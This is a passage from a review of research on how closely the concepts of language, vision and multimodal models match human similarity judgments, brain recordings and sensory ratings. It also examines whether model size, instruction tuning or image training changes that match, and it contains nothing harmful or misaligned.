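GPT-5.4, a commercial OpenAI model, doesn't fit the trend. The researchers included it as a rough upper bound, but several of the open models scored higher despite much lower benchmark scores. The question format probably wasn't the problem, since GPT-5.4 can follow a one-line question. It may weigh the relations between objects differently from people. The task also differed, because people judged photographs and the model was given words.

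The other exception is FastText, a much older and smaller system that assigns each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to occur with. The researchers used these vectors directly instead of asking it questions, and it scored notably high. Simple word statistics must therefore capture a good part of how people judge similarity among concrete objects. If so, large models have less to gain from size on this task than on reasoning or coding. FastText's high score also suggests that some of the low scores reflect how the models were prompted.

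### Scoring vectors and answers separately

*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by scoring both the internal vectors and the written answers of 32 open language models with between 270 million and 9 billion parameters. For comparison, 1,322 people had judged which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, with at least 17 judgments per triplet. A model's score is the share of 2,539 triplets on which it agrees with the majority, so guessing gives about 50%. For the vectors, the researchers counted the word with the higher cosine similarity to the third word as the model's choice, and reported the score from each model's best layer.

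| Instruction-tuned model | Parameters | Agreement of vectors | Agreement of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 78% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 81% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 82% | 82% |

The vectors of even the smallest of these models suggest human-like concepts, but the answers suggest that models acquire them as they grow. The smallest Qwen model's answers were no better than guesses, although only 4% were in the wrong format. The gap between vectors and answers was most extreme in Apple's OpenELM. The 450-million-parameter base version had the best vectors of any base model, at 82%, while the tuned version never gave a usable answer.

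Instruction tuning raised the vectors' agreement from 66–67% to 78–80% in the Qwen2.5 models and from 59% to 78% in Minitron 4B, but by only one or two points in the Llama models. Some of the increase may come from the test itself, because base models received a bare word and tuned models received it inside a chat template. In Gemma 2 9B, the vectors' agreement rose from 77% to 82%. In the prompted test by Studdiford and colleagues, tuning raised the same model's R² from 0.178 to 0.440. The two scores aren't on the same scale, but the contrast suggests that much of the gain in the prompted test comes from a better ability to answer.

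The average person also agrees with the majority 82% of the time. Linhardt and colleagues call this human-level, but a model that always sided with the majority would score 100%. The remaining gap did not shrink consistently with size. For example, when *cat* was given with the options *rat* and *meow*, most people chose *meow*, but every base model's vectors favoured *rat*. The researchers suggest that people sometimes choose by association where models choose by type, though they warn that they looked at only a few examples. The vectors also gave little indication of which triplets divided people, and larger models were no better at this.

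Two models were trained to reason step by step. In the larger one, with 7 billion parameters, the vectors agreed with the majority on 71% of triplets, while the answers the model gave after writing out its reasoning agreed on about 80%. Reasoning can apparently make up for vectors that match people less well. Linhardt and colleagues note that the base model's mathematical training could also have lowered the vector score.

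Other evidence from vectors also suggests that size gives little advantage. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) found that larger models matched human ratings of sentence similarity slightly less well than smaller ones. However, it averaged the vectors of the final layer, and larger models may represent meaning more clearly in their middle layers.

### Does one model give the same structure in every task?

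If prompted answers reveal a model's concepts, different tasks should reveal the same concepts. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They derived similarities from three tasks: listing the features of each thing, choosing which of two things is more like a third, and rating the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. The human similarities agreed closely across tasks, even though the feature lists came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium and the other judgments from online workers in the United States. The squared Procrustes correlations were 0.96 for features and triplets, 0.84 for features and ratings, and 0.72 for triplets and ratings.

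The same tasks gave less consistent maps for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, mostly because of its pairwise ratings. These accounted for only 51% of the variation in human ratings, and for less than half of the variation in GPT-3's own feature and triplet maps. Its feature lists accounted for 89% of the variation in the human feature map, and its triplet choices for 80% in the human triplet map. GPT-3's features and triplets agreed at 0.72, the same as the lowest human value.

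Suresh and colleagues conclude that the model may have no stable conceptual core, because a transformer recomputes each word's vector from the surrounding text. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3 was bad at using a seven-point scale. Asking models to reason before answering brought their maps closer to the human ones but made only some of the models more consistent across tasks. The study covers 30 concepts, and its models are now several generations old, so it can't show whether newer systems are more coherent.

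Models can also seem more human-like when their ratings are compared directly with people's than when the relations between those ratings are compared. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4's ratings of figurative sentences, including sarcasm and slang, typically correlated with people's at between 0.60 and 0.90. Agreement was substantially lower for the pattern of similarities among the sentences.

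### Results from 2026 models

Newer models also show a difference between how human-like their concepts are without extra training and how human-like training can make them. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) tested models that accept both text and images, at 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. Without extra training, the larger models came closer to human triplet judgments. After training on 80,000 human judgments, all three scored between 56.2% and 57.0%, with the largest scoring slightly lower than the others. The smallest model could evidently learn the human pattern as well as the largest, at least from this much data. The paper predicts that more and richer human data would raise the limit on these scores, and that more capable models would then benefit.

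The closest evidence on the most capable commercial systems concerns human behaviour in general rather than concepts specifically. *CogGym* (2026) gives models text versions of psychological experiments and measures how much of the variation in people's average responses the models predict.

| Model | R² on text experiments |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 |
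| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 |
| Human reference | 0.93 |

Each model's score has a margin of error of about 0.03. The best recent systems score higher than a small open model, but GPT-5.2 does no better than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, even though the gap between the two is very large on other benchmarks. These experiments don't measure similarity between concepts, so they only show that a more capable model isn't necessarily comparably better at predicting people.

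### Brain recordings and the length of the vector

Researchers can avoid prompts by comparing language models with brain recordings of people who read or listen to the same text. As with image models, they fit a linear map from the model's vectors to the brain's responses. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023), predictions of three people's brain responses improved with the logarithm of model size, by about 15% between 125 million and 30 billion parameters. *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024) compared 28 models and found a correlation of 0.95 between the logarithm of parameter count and how well the models predicted the most reliable quarter of the brain signals. No property in the odd-one-out and triplet studies had a correlation close to 0.95.

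But larger models also have longer vectors, and each entry gives the regression one more predictor. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models*, tested how much of the trend comes from the extra predictors alone, using two sets of fMRI recordings and three sets of reading times. In one fMRI set, each regression had only about 200 to 300 sentences to learn from, while the largest model supplied 9,216 predictors per sentence.

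As a control, the researchers compared each size of Pythia, a family of models with published training checkpoints, with the same network before training, when its weights are random. Even random weights mix information about the current word and the words before it. A wider network produces more of these mixtures, so the regression is more likely to find some that follow the brain's response. On four of the five datasets, larger untrained networks also predicted brain responses better than smaller ones, at every depth tested.

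Lin and colleagues then subtracted each untrained network's score from that of its trained version. This gain from training fell significantly with size in 14 of 20 tests, which covered five datasets at four network depths. On three of the datasets, it reached zero at a few billion parameters. The trend held with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so limits the advantage of having many predictors.

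This is strong evidence that the raw scaling curves exaggerate the benefit of size, but weaker evidence that larger models become less like the brain. A trained and an untrained network can have equal scores while predicting different parts of the signal, and subtracting one score from the other would then hide what training had added. Lin and colleagues also describe a study by AlKhamissi et al. that selected the same number of units from every model and found neither an improvement nor a decline with size. Both controls remove the positive trend, but only the comparison with untrained networks reverses it.

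López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies and judged that, on balance, larger and more capable models match the brain better. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) also reports a closer match in larger models, though not for every kind of meaning. It is uncertain how much of this advantage would remain after controlling for vector length. The amount of training text seems to matter little beyond a modest level. In one of the reviewed studies, by Hosseini et al., models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions.

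The brain studies disagree about instruction tuning. López-Cardona and colleagues cite Aw et al., who found that it improved the match with brain activity by 6% on average across 25 models, and Gao et al., who found no significant benefit after controlling for size. In the triplet study by Studdiford and colleagues, instruction tuning remained the strongest predictor with size held fixed. Tuning may improve a model's answers more than it changes the representations behind them, which would explain the contrast between the brain and triplet results.

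## Learning from images and text together

Most people learn the word "lemon" while looking at lemons, which they have also smelled, tasted and squeezed. Learning a word's meaning partly by perceiving what it refers to is called grounding. A language model trained only on text gets just the word and the sentences around it. Many recent language models also train on pictures, but they tend to be larger than earlier ones too. If their concepts are more human-like, either change could be the reason.

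Models are usually trained on images and text in one of two ways. Some, such as CLIP, learn to match images with captions. Vision-language models such as Qwen2.5-VL instead attach an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns an image into a series of vectors, and a small network converts these to the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes these vectors together with the words of a question and predicts the answer one word at a time.

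Both designs ground words only in sight. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* points out that most work on grounding language models has used images or video and neglected senses such as taste and smell.

### What text can and can't teach

On one view, text already contains most of the structure of perception, because people constantly write about what they see, hear and touch. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which people born with little or no sight represent colours much as sighted people do. Descriptions can also preserve much of what people use to judge pictures. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) had 63 people judge the similarity of 100 photographs of scenes and, separately, of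 100 matching captions. The researchers report that the two kinds of judgment share a structure. However, people who write captions have seen the pictures and choose what to mention.

The rival view is that sensing and acting are part of the concept itself, so someone who has only read about lemons, however much, lacks part of what other people mean by the word. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, describe current theories as giving a role to both language and the senses, so the disagreement is mainly about which parts of a concept each can provide.

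The two views predict different effects of scale. If text contains the perceptual structure, larger models trained on more text should keep developing more human-like concepts. If some of that structure can come only from the senses, text-only models should level off on that part, however large they get.

### Human ratings of 4,442 words

Xu and colleagues compared language models with two large sets of human word ratings. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on properties such as how pleasant, exciting, concrete or easy to imagine they are. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience the thing a word refers to through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body. The two sets share 4,442 words. The researchers used seven non-sensory properties from the Glasgow Norms, and the six sensory and five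 motor ones from the Lancaster Norms.

The researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, using versions from 2023 or shortly after. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini on text and images. When asked how strongly they experience something through the senses, the models replied that they have no body, so the researchers asked how strongly humans experience it. The answers therefore measure what a model can report about human experience.

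The models' ratings matched people's best on the non-sensory properties. For pleasantness, the correlation with the average human rating was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. For excitement, it was 0.64 for both. All four models matched human ratings significantly less well on sensory and motor properties, although GPT-4 still reached 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand and arm.

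The researchers also checked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that the model did worse in 16 of 28 combinations of model and non-sensory property, but the same was true in only 4 of 24 combinations for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. All six of those sensory and action cases involved GPT-4.

When the researchers compared whole patterns of similarity between words, the difference between domains depended on the developer. For the OpenAI models, the correlation with people was about 0.02 lower in the sensory domain than in the non-sensory one, but about 0.21 lower in the motor domain. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower in both domains. Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor correlations are lower because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because motor knowledge depends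 more on having a body. Training on more text could help only if the first explanation is right.

To estimate the effect of images, Xu and colleagues measured how closely each property is related to vision in the human ratings. Visual strength correlates at 0.69 with ease of imagining, 0.62 with concreteness and 0.01 with taste. They then tested whether the models trained on images had improved most on the properties more closely related to vision. A property's correlation with visual strength accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. GPT-4's correlation with human ratings of concreteness was 0.93, up from 0.71 for GPT-3.5, but it made no progress on excitement.

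This is what one would expect if images help, but each comparison involves only one pair of models and 18 properties. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the models in each pair also differ in other ways that their developers have not disclosed. Images alone don't easily explain some of their other results. On taste, GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people was 2.79 standard deviations below their agreement with one another. GPT-4 reduced that gap to 0.05, a larger reduction than on the visual ratings, although pictures reveal little about taste. DeepSeek-V3, a later open model trained on text, also performed about as well as GPT-4. Better training on text could therefore explain a good part of the gain.

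### Judgments in six sensory domains

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, reached a different conclusion about GPT-4. They described pairs of stimuli to three GPT models in text, giving colours as the codes that computers use for them, for instance. The models rated how similar each pair would seem, and the researchers correlated the ratings with people's. The best results were:

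| Domain | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Speech consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because the average ratings of two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.63, compared with 0.95 for pitch. The researchers collected the human data for these two domains themselves, so the models can't have learned the answers in training.

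The models also reproduced some well-known features of perception. People hear two notes an octave apart as especially alike, so a map of pitch similarity forms a spiral that returns to nearly the same place every octave. GPT-3's pitch judgments produced the same spiral, though it was the oldest of the three models. GPT-4's colour judgments produced the colour wheel.

GPT-4's correlation with people's judgments was higher than the other models' average by similar amounts for colour (0.15), pitch (0.16), taste (0.16) and consonants (0.14). Colour should have improved the most if images had caused the improvement, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute it to richer training on text. Showing GPT-4 the colours themselves also did not help. Its judgments correlated with people's at 0.77 for images, 0.79 for colour names and 0.84 for colour codes.

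These strong results for hearing are compatible with the weak sensory ratings in the study by Xu and colleagues because the tasks require different knowledge. A frequency specifies a tone exactly, and many texts explain that doubling the frequency raises a note by an octave. A model can combine these facts without having heard anything. Far fewer texts state how strongly people experience "justice" or "habit" through hearing. A model may therefore learn from text how sensations relate to one another but still be poor at estimating how much each sense contributes to the meaning of an ordinary word.

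### Teaching a model to give human-like sensory ratings

A model's poor ratings don't prove that it lacks the knowledge to give better ones. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. Its ratings of how strongly people experience things through sight had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, so training on images had not been enough to produce human-like answers. Across all eleven sensory and motor properties, the RSA score comparing its similarities between words with people's was 0.192.

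Fine-tuning on human ratings of English words raised the RSA score to 0.724. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.577, so the model had learned more than the ratings it was trained on. The Dutch ratings covered only sensory properties, yet the score for motor properties also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345. Fine-tuning on questions and answers brought much smaller gains.

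One explanation for the improvement is that GPT-4o-mini already had much of the necessary information and learned how to use it in ratings. But the fine-tuning data also contained information about human senses, so, as with linear probes, the model may have learned some of it from that data. Still, the model improved without any new pictures, sounds or physical experience. Its ratings for taste and smell improved the least, which Wu and colleagues attribute to most words scoring close to zero on both in the human data.

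*The Grounding Gap* (2026) also found a difference between models' answers and their internal representations. The properties that 21 language models listed for abstract concepts differed consistently from those people give. However, the researchers found features inside Google's Gemma models that relate to the senses, the body's internal states and social experience, so some of this information was present even though the models did not use it as people do.

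### Objects and rocks

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied whole objects rather than individual properties in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They collected 4.7 million triplet judgments, about as many as the human dataset contains, on the 1,854 THINGS objects from a text-only language model and a multimodal one. They derived 66 dimensions from these judgments, the same number as in the analysis of human judgments. The dimensions were interpretable and grouped objects by meaning much as people do. They also matched activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, faces and places.

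Du and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) conclude that the models' representations share key aspects of human ones but are not identical to them. Interpretable dimensions are fairly weak evidence of a close match, because any system that sorts animals from tools will produce some. A better test is whether the model makes the same choices as people. According to Xinhua (2025), multimodal models did so more consistently than the others in this study. But as with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, comparing different models can't show that images caused the difference.

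In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) used 360 photographs of rocks from 30 geological categories. Everyday names are little help in telling these pictures apart. They asked vision-language models to rate the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. For CLIP-type models and ordinary image classifiers, they computed distances between the vectors representing the photographs. They reduced each model's similarities to an eight-dimensional map and aligned it with a human map whose dimensions include lightness, grain size and shininess. The alignment allowed each dimension to stretch separately, so it was more lenient than the Procrustes score in the comparison of 77 language models.

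They also used the maps to predict how people who had learned ten rock categories would classify 120 rocks. They assumed that a learner compares a new rock with remembered examples. An example at distance d from the new rock has a similarity to it of exp(−c·d), where c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The more similar a category's examples are to the new rock, the more likely the learner is to choose that category.

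| Source of the map | Average correlation with human dimensions | Correlation for red–green hue | Variation in human classification explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity ratings | – | – | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.32 | 89.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 0.41 | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.75 | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.69 | 0.52 | 74.4% |
| CLIP-type model (EVA02-E) | 0.65 | 0.09 | 72.9% |
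| ResNet-50 classifier | 0.54 | 0.01 | 55.0% |

The vision-language models matched the human dimensions best, followed by the CLIP-type model and then the classifier. Across all the models, larger ones also tended to better match people's judgments of how similar the rock categories are, with notable exceptions.

Maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout even predicted people's classifications better than the map based on human similarity ratings. The human map contains a lot of noise because most pairs of rocks had received only one or two ratings, and Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models supply a cleaner version of it. When they added five more human-rated dimensions and fitted the weight of each dimension, the human map explained 92.1% of the variation and GPT-4o's map explained 92.7%.

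Hue is another feature that a model can represent but give little weight. GPT-4o's correlation for hue was only 0.32 in an eight-dimensional map, but rose to 0.80 when the researchers used ten dimensions and rotated the result onto the human map. Its ratings contained information about hue, but other differences between the rocks took up most of the eight dimensions.

The ranking doesn't show whether training a language model on images is better than caption matching, because the vision-language models received both pictures at once and could compare them directly, whereas the CLIP-type model represented each picture separately. Sanders and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the difference in ranking. The study also covered only rocks, so the same pattern may not hold for other kinds of object.

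### Matching objects without their names

RSA starts from the knowledge of which human object corresponds to which model object. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating fine- and coarse-grained structural correspondences between deep neural networks*, a study in the journal *Neural Networks*, removed this information. They gave an algorithm only the distances among the 1,854 THINGS objects in the human data and in a model, and had it work out which objects correspond. The method, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, looks for the assignment T that minimises

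Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Tᵢₖ Tⱼₗ

where D is the human table of distances, D′ is the model's table, and Tᵢₖ says how strongly the algorithm matches human object i to model object k.

Suppose the human distances are 1 between cat and dog, 4 between dog and car, and 5 between cat and car. The model has three unlabelled points, with distances of 1.1 between P and Q, 4.2 between Q and R, and 5.1 between P and R. If P is the cat, Q the dog and R the car, the squared differences add up to 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. Swapping the cat and the dog raises the total to 1.86, so the algorithm selects the first assignment. The researchers can then reveal the labels and check whether P was the model's point for cat. If it was the point for dog, the algorithm picked the wrong animal but still got the broad category right.

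CLIP-type models consistently matched people well on individual objects and on broad categories. Self-supervised models did much less well on both, although their representations of objects still formed clusters that reflected broad human categories. A model can get a high RSA score largely by separating animals from tools, so the CLIP result is stronger evidence of a detailed match than a high RSA score alone.

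Takahashi and colleagues take their results as evidence about the role of language in forming precise object concepts. Captions could well help models form such concepts, because they distinguish things that look alike but have different uses. But CLIP-type models typically also train on far more varied pictures than many self-supervised models, and the label-trained ViT-G/14 matched people's odd-one-out choices about as well without captions. Captions may therefore help without being necessary.

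### Do images help when models compare words?

A model that does well with pictures doesn't necessarily do better with words. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, tested seven text-only embedding models, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search, and five image-text models of the CLIP type. They showed 115 people two pairs of items at a time and asked which pair was more similar. The items were words, pictures or a mixture of both. They took the pair with the higher cosine similarity as a model's choice. With two options, guessing would give about 50% agreement.

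Text-only models agreed with people on 57–69% of the word comparisons. The five image-text models agreed with people on 59–64% of the picture comparisons, but all of them did worse when both pairs consisted of words, and some fell below 50%. They averaged 52–57% across all the comparisons, which include tests with pictures that the text-only models didn't take.

Li and colleagues suggest that fitting pictures and words into one space leaves less room for fine distinctions between words. This is plausible, but the benchmark supports it only weakly. It contains 100 different word comparisons, and the people who judged them barely agreed with one another. On comparisons that exactly two people had judged, κ, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.056. The words were grouped at random, so many questions probably had no clear answer. The models also differ in age and training data, not only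 in whether they learned from images.

The comparison of 77 language models by Studdiford and colleagues had similar results. When analyzed alone, training on images made no detectable difference to how well a model matched human similarity judgments (t = 0.34). In the joint regression, the coefficient for image training was −0.102, which predicts an R² about 0.1 lower for a model trained on images than for an otherwise similar text-only model. That is a large difference, since the best model's R² was only 0.492.

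However, the standard error was 0.052, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −0.20 to 0, so the result only just reaches statistical significance. Studdiford and colleagues included few multimodal models and warn against firm conclusions about them. With so few, one or two models with unusual training could change the coefficient considerably. The task also presented objects as words, so it can't show whether training on images improves judgments about pictures. Vision-language models did well in the study of rocks, but that study had no text-only models for comparison.

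None of these studies held model size and training data fixed while adding images. The joint regression adjusts for model size and amount of text, but not for what the training data contain. A direct test would train the same network twice on the same text, once with captioned pictures added. Because the pictures would also add training data and compute, the test would need a third network trained on the same text and pictures, but with the captions shuffled. Only the network with correct captions could learn what the words refer to, so an advantage over the one with shuffled captions would be evidence for grounding.

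## How the choice of judgment and measure changes the trend

Larger models match people better in some of the comparisons described so far, and no better or even worse in others. Differences between the models explain part of this. But the studies also asked people for different judgments and scored the answers differently, and either choice can change whether the match improves or worsens with size.

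### Distorted copies of a picture

Some judgments concern how a picture looks rather than what it shows. In the BAPPS dataset, people see a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions, and say which version is closer to the original. A network can make the same choice by picking the version whose vector is closer to the original's. According to Google (2022), networks trained only to label ImageNet photographs match people's choices much better than formulas that compare the pixels directly.

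AlexNet and VGG, the networks best known for matching people's judgments of image similarity, are not very accurate image classifiers by later standards. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and Kalchbrenner (2022) tested whether more accurate classifiers match these judgments better. Among modern ResNets, EfficientNets and vision transformers, the more accurate networks agreed less with people. When they varied settings such as depth, width and training time, agreement rose with accuracy up to a point, then fell as accuracy rose further. Shallow ResNets, and ResNets trained for fewer than five passes through ImageNet, agreed with people as well as the best earlier networks, which had been trained directly on human similarity judgments.

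A researcher would conclude that greater accuracy makes models more human-like after testing only weak networks, but less human-like after testing only strong ones.

Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) directly examined model size in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* They used TID2013, which has 3,000 pairs of original and distorted pictures, made by applying 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths to 25 photographs. People had rated the quality of each distorted picture. For each pair, the researchers measured the distance between the vectors a vision transformer produced for the two pictures, then computed the rank correlation between these distances and the human ratings. The correlation was weaker for larger models. It was also weaker for models with longer training, stronger data augmentation (altering the training pictures, such as by cropping them) or more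 regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training pictures).

They attribute the effect of longer training to overfitting, but their other results make this doubtful. When the total number of pictures seen was held fixed, models trained on 1.3 million different pictures scored about the same as models trained on 13 million, although each picture in the smaller collection must have appeared about ten times as often. Regularisation, which is supposed to reduce overfitting, also lowered the scores. The total amount of classification training seems to matter more than how often each picture is repeated.

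A likely reason is that a classifier has to give a sharp photograph of a cat and a blurred one the same label. The better it learns to ignore blur, the closer together it places the two pictures. People also label both pictures as cats, but they can still report that one is blurred. A model may therefore score low on TID2013 because it has discarded visual detail, and it could still have a human-like concept of a cat.

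### Learning a category from a few examples

In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) had people use their concepts to learn something new. In one task, 91 participants gave THINGS pictures to one of two dinosaurs with different tastes, and learned from feedback over 120 trials which pictures each dinosaur wanted. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the pictured object was. In the other task, 82 participants chose between two pictures 60 times. After each choice they saw how many points each picture was worth, which depended on one of the same three properties. No picture appeared twice, so participants couldn't memorise the answers.

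The researchers tested 86 representations from published models on both tasks. For each trial, they fitted a simple linear model to the representation's vectors and the correct answers from earlier trials, and used it to predict the next answer. They then measured how well these predictions accounted for what participants chose:

R² = 1 − L(model) / L(random)

L is the sum, over all trials, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice. A model that guesses gives each choice a probability of 50% and scores 0. A model that gives the participant's choice a probability of 70% on every trial scores 1 − 0.357/0.693, or about 0.49.

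All but one of the representations predicted human choices better than chance. CLIP models took the top seven places in the category task and the top six in the reward task. With language models left out, larger models tended to predict human choices better (a rank correlation of 0.48), as did models trained on more images (0.52).

Demircan and colleagues contrast this with the results of Muttenthaler and colleagues, who found no size trend across 78 image models, and suggest that learning tasks demand more than similarity judgments do. Another reason may be that the learning tasks have correct answers, which people usually found. A model that learns the rule quickly will predict most human choices even if it makes different mistakes, and larger models are generally better at tasks with correct answers. Better performance on the tasks was one of the factors associated with better predictions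 of people's choices.

The method also handles the weight of each feature differently from the odd-one-out scores. Like a linear probe, the fitted model can pick out a property that contributes little to overall similarity. But it has at most 119 examples to learn from, so it will find prominent properties more easily. One would therefore expect the results to resemble both zero-shot and probed scores to some extent. The researchers compared how the models ranked on the learning tasks and on other tests:

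| Other test | Rank correlation with the learning tasks |
|---|---|
| THINGS odd-one-out task, with a linear probe | 0.61 |
| THINGS odd-one-out task, zero-shot | 0.54 |
| Similarity ratings from Peterson et al. | 0.35 |
| Fine-grained choices between similar-looking pictures | none found |
| ClickMe, which records the parts of a picture people find useful | −0.48 |

The correlations with the odd-one-out task are only moderate, even though they partly result from how the learning tasks were designed. Those tasks use THINGS pictures, and their hidden rules come from an analysis of THINGS judgments.

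The size trend comes from a mixed collection in which the CLIP models also had the largest training sets, of 400 million to 2 billion images. To separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data, the researchers compared models that others had trained on one collection of about 15 million captioned pictures. At every size, models trained to match pictures with captions predicted people's judgments better than SimCLR models, which learn from the pictures alone, and models trained with both objectives did best. However, the SimCLR models separated object categories more clearly and matched the hidden properties more closely than the caption-trained models. In the full collection, models that did these two things better had also predicted people's judgments better. Because those correlations reversed in the controlled comparison, the correlation with size also calls for caution.

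### Using the same parts of a picture

The negative correlation with ClickMe means that models that learn categories as people do tend to rely on different parts of a picture from those people use. Researchers use a saliency map to find which parts a network relies on. The map shows how strongly changing each pixel would affect the network's answer. They compare it with a map of the regions that people marked as useful for recognising the object. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) cites evidence that different people attend to similar places when they look for and recognise objects, so an average human map is a reasonable standard.

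Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues made this comparison for many ImageNet networks in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022). They found a trade-off between accuracy and agreement with people in ClickMe, in an earlier dataset called Clicktionary and in their own experiments.

Training can avoid the trade-off between accuracy and agreement with people. Fel and colleagues added a training signal, the neural harmonizer, that rewards a network for relying on the image regions people use. These networks agreed with people significantly better than any others they tested and were still highly accurate. Linsley and colleagues used a similar training signal, and their networks also became better at predicting the activity of monkey neurons.

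But on Demircan and colleagues' learning tasks, harmonized networks were more accurate on average without consistently predicting people's choices better. Fine-tuning models with DreamSim, which uses human similarity judgments of computer-generated pictures, made those predictions worse. Training a model to be more human-like in one respect can therefore make it less human-like in another.

Demircan and colleagues suggest that agreeing with people about individual pixels may conflict with agreeing with them about meaning. For example, a network that recognises boats partly by the water around them would do badly on ClickMe, where people mark the boat, but it could still treat boats and ferries as closely related, as people do.

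### Broad and fine similarity

Similarity judgments also vary in how fine a distinction they require. Judging how alike two species of butterfly are requires a finer distinction than judging whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. Colin and colleagues studied whether people can understand the features of six vision transformers. They measured fine and coarse similarity separately, along with agreement about picture regions, and correlated each measure with how well people could predict where a model's features would appear in a new picture.

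| Type of agreement with people | Dataset | Correlation with how well people located the features |
|---|---|---|
| Picture regions | human attention maps | 0.14 |
| Fine similarity | NIGHTS | −0.41 |
| Fine similarity | Levels | 0.20 |
| Coarse similarity | Levels | 0.71 |
| Coarse similarity | THINGS | 0.84 |

With only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and only the THINGS result does. The low values don't prove that the other types of agreement are irrelevant, but the table gives a reason to treat the three types separately, since a model can rely on the same regions as people and represent them with features that people find hard to understand. Five of the six models are the same size, so the study can't show how any type of agreement changes with scale.

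Colin and colleagues cite earlier work in which nearly all models agreed closely with people on fine similarity, but less closely on coarse similarity. If that holds generally, larger models have little room to improve on fine similarity, and a flat trend could reflect agreement that was already high. That explanation would not fit a flat trend on THINGS, where models remain well short of the noise ceiling without a probe.

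### How fitting changes a ranking

A linear probe can correct the weight a model gives each feature, so models that differ mainly in those weights may make nearly the same predictions after fitting. Avitan and Golan observed this in their 20 image models by making the probe more flexible in steps. They started with the unaltered vectors, then gave each number in the vector its own weight, then used a map that reduces every vector to ten new numbers, and finally used a full linear map. Average accuracy on the THINGS triplets rose at every step. With the full map, several models came close to the noise ceiling, and no model was significantly better than all the others.

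Their simulations tested whether the highest score still identifies the right model when the answers are known to come from one of the 20. A random guess would be right 5% of the time.

| Number of triplets used for fitting | How often the right model came first |
|---|---|
| A few thousand | less than 20% |
| 100,000 | less than 50% |
| 4.2 million | less than 80% |

Even a study with 100,000 human judgments, a large number for psychology, would therefore pick the wrong model more than half the time. Larger models often have longer vectors, which give the map more numbers to adjust, but this wasn't the main problem, since reducing every model to 500 dimensions did not improve the results. In a larger set of 30 models, the simulations with the most data identified even the right type of training (supervised, unsupervised or image-text) only 73.7% of the time.

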